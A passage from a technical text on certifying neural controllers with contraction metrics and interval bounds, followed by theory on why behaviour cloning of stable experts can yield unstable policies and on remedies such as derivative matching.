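Most of them are unnecessary. μ(G) is the largest value of vᵀGv over vectors v of length 1, and vᵀGv is the sum of the terms Gᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ. To make the sum as large as possible, we take the upper end of Gᵢⱼ if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and the lower end if their signs differ. The worst corner therefore depends only on the signs of v, and ten entries have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. Harapanahalli and colleagues take this reduction from a 1994 theorem by Rohn. (Reversing every sign gives the same corner, so 512 checks would do.)

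The result is exact for the given intervals, but the intervals may be too wide. Entries that depend on the same state change together, while the intervals let each entry take its worst value separately.

Davydov uses a test that requires less computation, with only one eigenvalue calculation per box. The test replaces each diagonal entry of the contraction matrix with its upper bound and each off-diagonal entry with its largest possible absolute value. The result is a Metzler matrix, meaning its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative. If the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at most zero, the inequality holds throughout the box.

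Discarding the signs of the off-diagonal entries does no harm with two states, because the eigenvalues of a symmetric two-by-two matrix do not depend on the sign of its off-diagonal entry. With more states, it can make the test reject a matrix that satisfies the inequality. For example, the n-by-n matrix whose entries are all −1 has eigenvalues 0 and −n, so it satisfies the inequality. Its Metzler version has −1 on the diagonal and +1 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is n − 2. For ten states, the test returns 8 when the correct answer is 0. Smaller boxes do not help here, because the test fails even when the box is a single point.

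### A certified quadrotor with ten states

Harapanahalli and colleagues used linear bounds, the matrix G and the corner checks to train a quadrotor controller together with its metric. The state consists of three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and outputs a 4-by-11 matrix. The four actions are the product of this matrix and the state with a constant 1 appended, so the network in effect supplies state-dependent feedback gains and offsets. A second network with the same hidden layers outputs the upper triangle of Θ. They certified contraction over the following region.

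| State variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Each position | −10 to 10 |
| Each velocity | −5 to 5 |
| Thrust per unit of mass | 2/3 to 4/3 of gravity |
| Roll and pitch | −22.5 to 22.5 degrees |
| Yaw | −90 to 90 degrees |

They divided this region into only 100 boxes by splitting the ranges of roll and pitch into ten parts each and leaving the other eight variables whole. Roll and pitch enter the equations of motion through sines and cosines, whereas position does not affect the accelerations at all. Checking the contraction inequality on all 100 boxes requires checking 102,400 corner matrices.

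The training loss adds the amount by which the bound on μ(G) exceeds zero to the amount by which the bound on M exceeds b. A loss of zero therefore proves the inequality and the metric bound over the whole region, whereas a loss of zero in Sun and colleagues' method would cover only the sampled states. Because the bounds are differentiable, training can change the weights to tighten the bounds and to make the loop contract faster.

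Training started on a copy of the region shrunk to 1% of its size in every direction. Each time the loss reached zero, the copy grew by another percentage point. With a = 1, b = 50 and c = 0.1, the full region took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card, including 62 seconds of compilation.

#### What the quadrotor certificate covers

The quadrotor follows a reference state x* and action u* with the tracking law introduced earlier, u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*. Harapanahalli and colleagues calculated the references from smooth curves for position and yaw, which are known to determine a quadrotor's remaining states and its actions.

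In simulation, the quadrotor started from random states in the certified region, including 100 for a reference shaped like a trefoil knot. Even trajectories that left the region returned and converged to the reference.

The proof covers few of these runs. For level flight, it applies only to starts within the distance of about 0.056 calculated earlier, whereas the random starts could be several units away in position alone. Harapanahalli and colleagues also leave for future work both input limits and a proof that the region is forward invariant. The convergence from distant starts is therefore an experimental result.

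### Dividing the region into boxes

Bounds usually tighten as the box shrinks, so a region that fails the test as a single box may pass when split into smaller ones. Davydov split the region this way in an earlier study of an inverted pendulum with two states, angle and angular velocity. The policy network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the metric network had two hidden layers of 32. Training used the Metzler test on a 16-by-16 grid of boxes and allowed for a finer grid if the loss did not reach zero within 2,000 passes.

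The region grew over 20,000 training passes from ±1.8 degrees and ±0.05 in angular velocity to ±160 degrees and ±5.33. Unlike the quadrotor policy, this one includes an actuator limit. A scaled tanh at its output keeps the torque within four times the largest torque that gravity can exert, so a motor with that limit could produce the torques the certified loop requires.

Davydov sets c = 0 to simplify the derivation and gives no positive contraction rate for the pendulum. With c = 0, the inequality shows only that distances do not grow. The deviation bound √(b/a) Lε/c then has no finite value, so the published result does not give an allowed action error. Repeating the check with a small positive c would show whether the pendulum has a useful rate.

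Dividing the region into equal boxes wastes computation where the inequality holds easily. An adaptive method splits only the boxes that fail the check. Halving every side of a box produces four pieces when the system has two states but 1,024 when it has ten, so Li and colleagues halve one side at a time. They choose either the longest side or the one that most affects the linear bound, measured by the side's length times the size of its coefficient.

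Preciado compared adaptive splitting with the grid on three finished metrics for a two-state system. The grid checks took about three seconds each. The adaptive checks used between 47 and 121 boxes and took about a tenth of a second or less, although the two methods proved slightly different margins. On a three-state system, nine of 20 adaptive runs reached the limit of 12,000 boxes without an answer, and the successful runs needed a median of about 10,000. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of states, even if it often starts much lower than with a grid.

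### Verification after training

Some methods train on samples and check the result afterwards. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a state that violates the inequality, and it proves the inequality if it shows that no such state exists. Fitzsimmons and Liu checked neural contraction metrics this way, as Preciado describes. These solvers accept many kinds of formula, but Li and colleagues point out that they scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

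The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN is a faster alternative for networks. It first uses gradient descent to look for a violation. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds over the whole box. If those bounds are too loose, it splits the box and processes up to tens of thousands of pieces in parallel. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

For loops in discrete time, Li and colleagues replace the matrix inequality with a scalar one that suits this verifier. Let f be the closed loop's step and Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x). The inequality is

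ΔᵀM(f(x))Δ ≤ ρ²δᵀM(x)δ

for every x in a forward invariant set and every displacement δ up to a chosen size that keeps x + δ in the set. It contains no Jacobian, so it also applies to networks with kinks. The cost is that the verifier has to search over x and δ together, which doubles the number of variables to 20 for a ten-state system. Both sides are also zero at δ = 0, so a bound that is even slightly loose cannot settle the boxes around that point.

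#### Proving that trajectories stay in the region

A Lyapunov function V can define the forward invariant set as the states in a box where V is below some level r. Li and colleagues check that from each of these states, V decreases and the next state is still in the box. Every trajectory that starts in the set therefore stays in it.

Preciado does the same by hand for a model of two connected power generators. The state consists of the deviation δ of the angle between them and its rate of change ω, with dδ/dt = ω and

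dω/dt = −ω/2 − sin(δ + π/3) + sin(π/3).

The energy of this system falls at the rate ω²/2. If the energy at a starting state is lower than at any point on the boundary of the box, the trajectory from that state cannot cross the boundary. The set of such states is smaller than the box. If the box limits both variables to ±0.25, the set reaches only about ±0.155 in ω.

### Retraining on counterexamples

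Counterexample-guided search alternates between training on samples and checking the inequality over the whole region. After each failed check, it adds the states that violate the inequality most to the training data. The resulting certificate is as reliable as the final check, regardless of how the training went.

The loop can get stuck even when the metric is valid. Suppose training requires h ≤ −0.05 at the samples, but the grid test requires −0.1 because of its safety margin. A metric with h = −0.07 everywhere has no training loss, so adding samples doesn't change it, and the test keeps rejecting it. In Preciado's experiments with a coarse grid of 121 points per axis, 19 of 20 runs got stuck this way.

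Raising the training margin to match the test made matters worse on the coarse grid, where none of the 20 runs produced a certificate. The larger margin led to metrics that changed more steeply with the state, which raised Λ and therefore the margin required next. In one run, Λ grew by a factor of almost ten million. With 2,001 points per axis, 19 of 20 runs succeeded with the matched margin and all 20 with a fixed one, so the improvement came from the finer grid.

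It is also unclear how much the counterexamples contribute. For the generator model, Preciado trained with and without them, using the same loss and number of training steps. Both versions certified all 20 runs on the ±0.25 box and none on the ±0.5 or ±0.75 boxes. An adaptation of Fitzsimmons and Liu's loss certified 18 runs on the smallest box and none on the others. That comparison concerns only the loss, because Preciado replaced their network design and solver.

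### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation. If a program calculates h = −10⁻¹⁷, the true value may be positive, which would invalidate a proof that depends on the sign. Preciado prevents this by rounding intervals outwards (lower bounds down and upper bounds up) so that they always contain the true value. The method treats the stored network weights as exact numbers and calculates polynomial coefficients with exact fractions. It can use ordinary arithmetic to reject a metric, which saves time, but it must use outward rounding to accept one.

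Harapanahalli and colleagues report no such safeguard for the quadrotor. Their training stops when the loss reaches zero, which can leave no slack to absorb rounding errors. These errors are probably much smaller than the looseness of the bounds, but a strict proof would repeat the final check with outward rounding, or at least require a small positive slack.

### Using slack to tolerate model error

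If the check proves h ≤ −s throughout the region, the loop contracts at the faster rate c + s/(2b), because M ⪯ bI. Alternatively, the slack s can allow for small model errors while keeping the rate c.

Let the real velocity differ from the model's by at most η, and its Jacobian by at most J. The velocity error changes how fast the metric varies along a trajectory, which raises h by at most mη, where m bounds how quickly M changes with the state. The Jacobian error raises h by at most 2bJ. The real system therefore contracts, in the same metric and at a rate of at least c, if

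mη + 2bJ < s.

In one of Preciado's examples, s = 0.0386, b = 5.94 and m = 1.87. For the model error he chose, the condition allows a velocity error of up to about 0.0032 and a Jacobian error of up to about 0.0028. The system's own velocity exceeds 6 in parts of the region, so the condition requires the model's velocity to be accurate to about 0.05% there. The Jacobian error uses up 85% of the slack. When Preciado made the model error four times as large as the condition allows, the inequality still held at every sampled state, so the real tolerance may be much larger.

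A good fit to data is not enough to determine η or J. Preciado fitted a quadratic model to 300 samples from noiseless trajectories, estimating the velocities from successive positions. The model matched these estimates with an average error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the estimates were slightly wrong, and the proven bounds on the model's velocity and Jacobian errors were both about 0.0005. Together these errors took up 95% of the slack of 0.005. Preciado could calculate the bounds only because he knew the true equations. For a real machine, an engineer would need an independent limit on how much the machine and the model can differ between measurements.

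### Constant metrics that were enough

A simple metric can make most of this work unnecessary. The two-state system in Preciado's main experiments is dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², with both variables between −2 and 2 and a required contraction rate of 0.4. With the constant metric diag(12, 1), the contraction matrix has rows (−14.4, 2x₁) and (2x₁, −1.2). Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 17.28 − 4x₁², is at least 1.28, which proves the inequality at every state in the region without a grid.

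The constant metric also gives a tighter bound on the deviation caused by action errors. Its factor √(b/a) is 3.5, while the trained metrics that passed had a median of 6.5 and nearly the same contraction rate, so their bounds would typically be almost twice as large.

For the generator model, the constant matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) proves a rate of 0.05 on the smallest box, where the neural metrics also succeeded. It fails on the two larger boxes, though another constant matrix might work there. Preciado found both constant metrics after seeing the neural results. These experiments show that the training and verification procedure can work, but they give no example of a system that needs a neural metric.

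### When verification fails

A failed check often means only that the bound was too loose. A positive upper bound on h over a whole box doesn't establish whether the inequality holds throughout the box. To check whether the violation is real, the engineer can evaluate h at the reported state with outward rounding. If the lower end of the resulting interval is positive, the state is a true counterexample and the metric is invalid there.

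If the result is inconclusive, it makes sense to split further before changing the networks. Preciado rechecked all the final metrics for the generator model with a limit of 65,535 boxes instead of 8,191 and no further training. Two metrics trained on counterexamples now passed on the middle box, so they had already been valid there and the original limit had been too low to prove it. No metric trained without counterexamples gained a certificate there, because those metrics had failed the required margin at sampled states, which further splitting cannot fix. Tighter bounds, such as linear ones in place of intervals, can also settle an inconclusive check.

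If a counterexample is true, the engineer has to retrain with samples around that state or choose a smaller region that excludes it. After changing the region, the engineer has to check again that the tube around the reference fits inside it.

Lowering the required rate c can help in both cases, though it loosens the deviation bound. Reducing c by r subtracts 2rM from the contraction matrix, which lowers h by at least 2ar. If the verifier's upper bound on h is v, a reduction of v/(2a) is enough, provided the rate stays positive. Suppose the quadrotor check had ended with a bound of 0.05 instead of zero. Since a = 1, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.075 would have completed the proof and raised the deviation bound from 71ε to 94ε.

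Before spending more time on a metric, the engineer should check the eigenvalues of the closed loop's Jacobian at each resting point in the region. Ṁ = 0 at these points, so whatever the metric, the inequality can hold only if every eigenvalue has a real part of −c or lower. In the generator model, the eigenvalues at the intended resting point have real part −0.25, so no metric can give a contraction rate above 0.25. The model also has an unstable resting point at δ = π/3. If the box included that point, the inequality could not hold over the box for any metric at any positive rate.

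## Why copying a stable expert can produce an unstable policy

Verification needs the equations of the closed loop, but in imitation learning the engineer may have only recordings. An expert (a person or an existing controller) performs the task n times, and each recording lists the states and actions over a horizon of H steps. An algorithm fits a policy to the recordings, and the policy then runs on the machine without the expert's help. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state.

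### Error on the expert's states and error in execution

Simchowitz and colleagues compare the expert-state error with the execution error. The expert-state error is the average difference between the learner's and the expert's actions in states the expert visits, summed over the H steps, which can be estimated from held-out recordings. The execution error is the learner's expected total cost minus the expert's when both run from the same starting states. Each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most one unit per unit change in state or action.

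Suppose the learned policy's own closed loop is exponentially incrementally ISS with constants C and ρ, and the policy's output changes by at most L per unit change in state. Then

execution error ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × expert-state error.

The proof compares runs in which the expert controls the first h steps and the learner controls the rest. Raising h one step at a time from 0 to H turns the learner's run into the expert's. Each increase changes only the action taken at one state on the expert's trajectory, and the learner controls every step after it. By the earlier bound on the Q-function, the total cost changes by at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the difference between the expert's and learner's actions at that state. Adding up the H changes gives the result.

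This factor was 22 in the one-variable loop, so an average action difference of 0.001 in the expert's states adds at most 0.022 to the cost per step, however long the run.

The bound requires the learner's closed loop to be stable, which the expert's stability does not guarantee. If only the expert's closed loop is stable, the learner's errors must instead be small in the states the learner itself reaches. Recordings of the expert are not enough to establish either condition, because the learner's stability depends on unknown dynamics and the learner may reach states the expert never visited.

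### Two systems that need opposite feedback

The systems x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − u(t) differ only in the sign of the action's effect. The table gives the factor by which each closed loop multiplies the state at every step.

| Policy | System with +u | System with −u |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u = −0.8x | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| u = 0.8x | 1.3 | −0.3 |

Suppose the expert uses u = −0.8x on the system with +u and u = 0.8x on the system with −u. Both systems are stable without control, and each policy makes its own system settle faster. But if either policy is applied to the other system, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 1.9 within 20 steps.

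A learner could immediately tell these two systems apart from the recordings. From x = 1, both experts bring the state to −0.3, but one uses the action −0.8 and the other uses +0.8. A learner that copies the recorded actions therefore gets the right policy. The crossing causes trouble only if both experts produce the same recordings.

### Hiding the difference from the expert's data

A second state variable makes identical recordings possible. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, a set of slides on their result, draw all the data on one axis of the plane, while the two systems differ only in how they respond to movement off that axis. With one choice of the construction's parameter, system 1 is

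x₁(t+1) = 1.25x₁(t) + 0.375x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = −0.375x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t) + u₂(t),

and system 2 is

x₁(t+1) = −0.9375x₁(t) + 0.375x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u₂(t).

Both systems are stable without control. The expert for system 1 uses u₁ = −1.25x₁ − 0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0.375x₁. The expert for system 2 uses u₁ = 0.9375x₁ − 0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0. With these policies, both systems have the same closed loop, in which x₁ becomes zero after one step and x₂ halves at every step.

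If a demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero. Both experts then take the same actions, u₁ = −0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0, and pass through the same states, so a learner cannot tell which system produced such demonstrations, however many it has.

The recordings determine how a linear learner should respond to x₂ but not how it should respond to x₁. Let its policy be u₁ = kx₁ − 0.375x₂. At each step, the loop then multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.9375 in system 2. Stable factors lie between −1 and 1, but these two factors are 2.1875 apart, so every k makes x₁ unstable in at least one system. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.156, gives a factor with magnitude of about 1.09 in both systems. Expert 1's exact policy would multiply x₁ by about −2.19 per step in system 2.

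Copying the data can do serious harm even though both systems are stable without control. In system 1 with no action, x₁ tends to grow by 25% per step, but it also pushes x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The −0.375x₂ term in the expert's action cancels that pull, which is harmless because the expert also corrects x₁ directly. A learner that copies the response to x₂ but ignores x₁ cancels the pull without correcting x₁.

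#### Where the initial error comes from

A learner that fits these linear experts exactly and starts on the x₂ axis would never leave it. To force an error, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the demonstrations in a separate region, where the x₁ coordinate of the next state is g(x) − u₁ and g is an unknown nonlinear function. The expert chooses u₁ = g(x), which takes the state exactly to zero, where it stays.

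The learner has to estimate g from finitely many examples, so its state ends up slightly off zero along x₁. The recordings contain no information about how to correct this deviation, and an unstable loop keeps amplifying it. Even infinitely long demonstrations would not help, because the expert stays at zero.

The full construction joins the two regions smoothly. Near zero, any smooth policy is approximately linear, so the calculation with k still applies. The learner could avoid the instability by ignoring the recorded actions on the x₂ axis, for example by taking no action there, but it would then make a large error on the expert's own states.

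### The lower bound for stable systems

The theorem turns this construction into a statement about all algorithms that learn from recordings alone. It covers what the paper calls simple policies, which have three properties:

- The action depends only on the current state, apart from random noise.
- The average action is a smooth function of the state, with its slope limited by L and its second derivatives by M.
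- The noise has the same distribution in every state.

Fix two integers, k ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2, and let ε = n^(−s/k). These integers determine how quickly more demonstrations improve the estimate of g. There is then a family of problems with k + 2 state variables, one distribution of starting states and one cost function. Every system in the family is exponentially incrementally ISS, both without control and under its expert, with the same C and ρ throughout. The dynamics and experts are deterministic and smooth. For every number of demonstrations n and every horizon H ≥ 2:

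- Some algorithm achieves an expected expert-state error of at most a constant times ε on every problem in the family, using simple policies.
- For every algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family leads to an expected execution error of at least a constant times the smaller of 1.05^H × ε and 1/(ML²).

The constants depend only on k and s. At H = 100, 1.05^H is about 131, and at H = 200 it is about 17,300. These numbers show how the bound grows with the horizon, not the ratio of the two errors in a particular problem, because the theorem gives no numerical values for its constants. The slides give 2^H for this case, but the paper proves 2^H only for systems that are unstable without control.

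More data can offset the growth, but how much more depends on how hard g is to learn. With s = 2 and k = 1, ε falls as 1/n², so keeping the bound at the same level for 100 extra steps requires about 11 times as many demonstrations. If k is 4 instead, ε falls as 1/√n, and the same 100 steps require about 17,300 times as many.

#### What the lower bound covers

The theorem restricts the policy and not the training method, so it covers offline and inverse reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning. Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded data and a known cost, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. The theorem applies to both provided they don't interact further with the system. Knowing the cost doesn't help, since every problem in the family has the same one.

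Adding the same kind of noise in every state doesn't help either, because two runs that receive identical noise separate just as they would without it. A second theorem shows that the large cost occurs with a probability that does not shrink as n or H grows, while the expert's cost is always zero. The high average is therefore not due to a few disastrous runs.

The ceiling 1/(ML²) limits the result more. If L = 10 and M = 100, it is 0.0001 times a constant, so the theorem does not rule out low execution error for steep policies. The theorem also requires second derivatives, so it does not cover networks built from rectified linear units, which do not have them everywhere. This is not evidence that such networks would do better.

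This is a worst-case result. Each algorithm does badly on at least one problem in a family constructed for the proof, but may do well on the others. The result does not estimate how often real robots have this structure. In the abstract of the published version, Simchowitz and colleagues claim only that stable dynamics with this property exist.

The argument also fails once the learner knows the dynamics. An algorithm could then search only policies whose closed loop is stable, and the bound with the factor C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) would apply, though the search might take a lot of computation. In the two-variable example, the learner would need much less information. One test push would identify the system, because when x₂ = 0 and there is no action, a small displacement in x₁ keeps its sign in system 1 and changes sign in system 2.

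### Why discrete actions are easier to imitate

An older result by Ross and Bagnell says that errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon, which seems to contradict exponential growth. Their bound depends on the number of steps on which the learner's action is not exactly the expert's. If the total future cost never exceeds B, the execution error is at most B times the expected number of these mismatches. This number can be small for a language model, which can often predict the next word exactly.

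A bound that counts how often the learner's action differs from the expert's is usually useless when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n exact samples, an algorithm can learn any such function with an average error of about 1/n, but in the worst case its prediction at a new point differs from the true value with probability 1. The bound then counts a mismatch at every step, no matter how small the errors are. Rounding the actions makes exact matches possible, but it adds a rounding error that an unstable loop can amplify.

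### Policies that escape the construction

The restriction to simple policies is necessary for stable systems. A one-variable problem shows why. Suppose the state follows either x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) or x(t+1) = −1.1x(t) + u(t), and the learner does not know which. A policy u = kx multiplies the state by k + 1.1 in the first case and k − 1.1 in the second. At least one of these factors has absolute value 1.1 or more, so no choice of k stabilizes both systems. Every smooth deterministic policy has the same problem near zero.

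A policy that changes with time can avoid it by alternating between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. One of the two cancels the state completely, so if the wrong one comes first, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.2 and then disappears at the next step. A policy with memory can do this more directly by working out the sign from the first state, action and next state, even if the learner does not know the number 1.1.

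Randomness helps if it depends on the state. For example, a policy can choose 1.1x or −1.1x with equal probability at each step. After t steps, the deviation is 2.2^t times its original size with probability 1/2^t, and zero otherwise. If the cost is the size of the deviation, capped at 1, a starting deviation of 0.0001 leads to an expected cost of at most about 0.0003 at any step. The average action is smooth because it is zero in every state, but the policy is not simple because the spread of its actions changes with the state.

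A deterministic policy without memory can also succeed if it is discontinuous. It divides the line into bands that narrow towards zero and uses 1.1x and −1.1x in alternate bands. In a band with the wrong sign, the deviation grows by at most a factor of 4.84 until it reaches the next band out, where the sign is right and the state goes to zero. This policy is hard to learn in practice because it changes sign infinitely often near zero.

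State-dependent randomness is the most relevant of these to current robotics because diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample, can represent several distinct actions for one state. Engineers usually choose diffusion policies to copy experts who solve a task in several ways, but the one-variable example suggests that these policies may also help when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

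Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound on the same problems for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages. This bound requires enough demonstrations and measures cost by root mean square, which gives more weight to rare large failures. It still grows as 1.05^H, but only up to ε raised to a power slightly below 1. For example, with ε = 0.0001 and a power of 0.9, the ceiling would be about 0.00025. Policies that execute several predicted actions without checking the state in between also fall outside the class of simple policies.

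### Systems that are unstable without control

If the system is unstable without control, no type of policy prevents this error growth in general. For any algorithm, including one that returns policies with memory, jumps or arbitrary randomness, there is an imitation problem on which the expected execution error is at least a constant times the smaller of 2^H × ε and 1. This holds even though the expert stabilises its own system in every problem and an algorithm can achieve an error proportional to ε on the expert's states.

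The one-variable tricks fail here because the proof uses dynamics that stretch the state at every step and rotate it in an unpredictable direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any action chosen in advance, so the action cannot cancel much of the growth. The rotation is different at each step, so information from earlier steps is useless.

The theorem covers horizons up to e^(d/8)/2, where d is the number of state variables, so H = 100 requires at least 43 state variables. Simchowitz and colleagues point out in their slides that unstable systems are common in aeronautics but less so in robotic manipulation, so the lower bound for stable systems is more relevant to most robot arms.

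### Expert data that cover the surroundings

Behaviour cloning can work without a model if the expert's states are spread out enough. The lower bounds rely on data that leave some directions unexplored. In the two-variable example, the expert's states after the first step all lie on a line, and many are exactly zero.

Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution well-spread if it has a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate within a convex region, and if only a small fraction p of states lie outside the region or close to its edge. They assume that the expert's states are well-spread at every step after the first, that the expert's loop is exponentially incrementally ISS, and that both policies are deterministic, bounded and smooth. The system itself may be unstable without control. If the expert-state error is small enough, the execution error is then at most

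constant × H d² C²/(1 − ρ)² × (expert-state error + √p).

The proof relies on the expert's stability and assumes nothing about the learner's loop. When the density changes slowly and the policies are smooth, a small average error on the expert's states implies a small error throughout a ball around most of them. The learner then usually stays close to the expert, by the same tube argument as for faulty observations.

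The bound grows linearly with the horizon, but its constants are large. With one state variable, C = 1, ρ = 0.9, and bounds of 1 on both the policies' size and their second derivatives, the stated factor is 4,000H. Since the total cost cannot exceed H, the bound is informative only if the expert-state error, summed over the whole run, is below 0.00025. The theorem shows that good coverage removes exponential growth, but it is little help in calculating how many demonstrations a real task needs. Random exploration while the expert is in control is one way to get good coverage.

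### A simulation of the hard case

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a version of system 1 with four state variables and a somewhat milder instability to see whether ordinary training fails on the construction. A learner that copied the response to x₂ and ignored x₁ would multiply x₁ by 1.125 per step, or about 39-fold over 31 steps. They trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations and tested them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states, 16 for each of five training runs. Because the expert keeps x₁ at zero, they measured failure by the largest |x₁| reached up to each step.

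Errors compounded strongly under behaviour cloning with a standard network. Diffusion policies did better, as did a method that adds noise to the states. Executing four or eight actions at a time improved the diffusion policies further, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

Taking zero actions or random ones eventually produced smaller errors than all of these learned policies. The errors were larger at first but did not accumulate, because the system is stable without control, so the learned feedback caused the growing errors. This does not make inaction a good policy, since the measure includes only x₁ and does not penalise a controller for failing to copy the expert's other actions.

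The simulation covers only one of the two systems. Under the theorem, an algorithm could succeed on that system and fail on the other, so the poor result for behaviour cloning is additional evidence about standard training. During a behaviour-cloning run, the execution cost rose while the validation loss fell. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given a policy that performed worse than earlier ones.

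## Keeping imitation errors bounded through the loss, the execution and the data

Clean recordings of an expert may never show how it corrects a deviation, and a policy trained on them can amplify its own errors exponentially if it corrects deviations wrongly. A practitioner can prevent this by changing the training objective, the form of the policy, the way the robot executes actions, or the recordings. Most of these remedies require either the expert's closed loop or the plant to be stable already. The plant is the system that receives the policy's actions, including any built-in motor controllers.

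### Restricting training to stable policies

The previous section showed that a learner with a small error on the expert's states stays close to the expert if the learner's own closed loop is stable. One way to keep imitation errors bounded is therefore to restrict training to policies with stable closed loops.

Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, describe the required stability with incremental gain stability. Start two trajectories in the same state, add errors e(t) to the actions of one, and let Δ(t) be the gap between them. As long as gaps and errors stay below 1, the definition requires

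Σ |Δ(t)|^a ≤ γ Σ |e(t)|

over every horizon, for constants a ≥ 1 and γ ≥ 1. A contracting loop satisfies this with a = 1 and γ = C/(1 − ρ), so the gaps add up to at most a fixed multiple of the errors. When a is larger, small gaps add very little to the left-hand side and can persist. Errors of 0.001 on each of 1,000 steps add up to 1. With γ = 1, a loop with a = 1 then has an average gap of at most 0.001, while one with a = 3 can have a gap of 0.1 at every step. The system dx/dt = −x³ + u behaves like this, since a constant error of 0.001 moves its resting point by 0.1.

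A Lyapunov function V(x, y) of two states can prove the property. V must lie between two multiples of a power of |x − y|. At each step, it must also fall by at least a multiple of |x − y|^a minus a term proportional to the error. Summing these bounds over the steps gives the inequality above.

The exponent a determines how many demonstrations are enough. For behaviour cloning restricted to stable policies, the number is proportional to

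qT^(2a − 2/a)/ε^(2a),

where q is the effective number of policy parameters, T is the horizon and ε is the permitted action error, summed over the learner's run. For a contracting expert, the horizon drops out. For a = 2, doubling the horizon requires eight times as many demonstrations, and halving ε requires 16 times as many instead of four. The number grows more slowly than the horizon only if a is below about 1.28.

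Tu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a variant of DAgger, a method that repeatedly runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states reached, and trains again. This bound depends more steeply on ε, with 2a² in place of 2a, but it is an upper bound, so it does not show that the method needs more data.

The restriction is hard to enforce in practice because it requires known dynamics, and training must reject every policy whose closed loop is unstable. A later paper by two of the same researchers reports that the original implementation enforced stability only heuristically, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the algorithm. An engineer with a model of the dynamics can instead train a policy in the ordinary way and then check that the closed loop is stable.

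### Matching the expert's derivatives

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the restriction on the learner and assumes only that the expert's loop is incrementally ISS in the nominal sense, where just one of the two trajectories receives errors. The method, Taylor series imitation learning, trains the policy to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions.

The derivatives of an expert's actions supply the information that clean recordings lack. In the two-variable example from the previous section, both experts take the same actions along the x₂ axis, but the derivative of u₁ with respect to x₁ is −1.25 for one and 0.9375 for the other. A learner trained on these derivatives can learn to correct a deviation in x₁.

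The one-variable loop with a = 0.9 shows how accurate the derivatives must be. An action error of ε causes a deviation of at most 10ε, so the loop stays within d of the expert's path if errors up to that distance never exceed d/10. Let e₀ be the action error on the path and e₁ the error in the derivative there. If the second derivatives of both policies are at most 1, the action error at distance d is at most e₀ + e₁d + d², and the guarantee needs some d with

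e₀ + e₁d + d² ≤ d/10.

With e₀ = 0.001 and e₁ = 0, the smallest such d is about 0.011. With e₁ = 0.05, no such d exists unless e₀ is at most 0.000625. Once e₁ reaches 0.1, no positive e₀ is small enough. The limit of 0.1 on e₁ is exact for this loop, because weakening the feedback by 0.1 raises the multiplier from 0.9 to 1.

#### How many derivatives to match

The expert's gain function γ determines how many derivatives the learner needs to match. Suppose γ(s) is at most a constant times s^(1/r) for small s, with r ≥ 1. The loop can then stay within a distance d of the path if the action errors are below a constant times d^r. Matching p derivatives leaves a remainder proportional to d^(p+1), which is small enough near the path if p + 1 exceeds r.

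For an exponentially stable expert, r = 1 and one derivative is enough. A cube-root gain has r = 3 and needs three derivatives. A larger r also requires more demonstrations, about 1/(ε^r δ) to keep the deviation within ε with failure probability δ. Halving ε therefore doubles the number when r = 1 and multiplies it by eight when r = 3.

If γ falls faster than linearly near zero and the error on the expert's path is small enough, matching the actions alone is sufficient. But γ cannot fall this fast when a small action error moves the next state in proportion to its size, as it does in most physical systems. Imitating most experts therefore requires matching at least one derivative as well.

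Pfrommer and colleagues tested this prediction on a simulated system with ten states, ten inputs and a gain of 5s^ν, with ν between 0.05 and 3. The theory predicts that matching actions alone works for ν above 1, matching one derivative as well works for ν above 1/2, and matching two works for ν above 1/3. Performance began to deteriorate near these values.

#### Where the derivatives come from

Automatic differentiation computes the expert's derivatives when the expert is a neural network. If the expert is a program that cannot be differentiated, a finite-difference version compares its actions in slightly shifted states. Neither option helps with a fixed set of recordings from a human operator, who cannot report how the action would have changed if the robot had been a millimetre further left.

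On simulated walking robots, the experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Matching one derivative greatly reduced the number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needed on the harder tasks. The resulting policies nearly matched or exceeded those from DAgger and from DART, which adds noise to the expert's actions during data collection. Performance was measured as a share of the expert's reward, so the results do not show how closely the policies' trajectories matched the expert's.

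The guarantee also assumes that new starting states come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) extends the method so that it depends less on this assumption.

### Policies that generate a contracting motion

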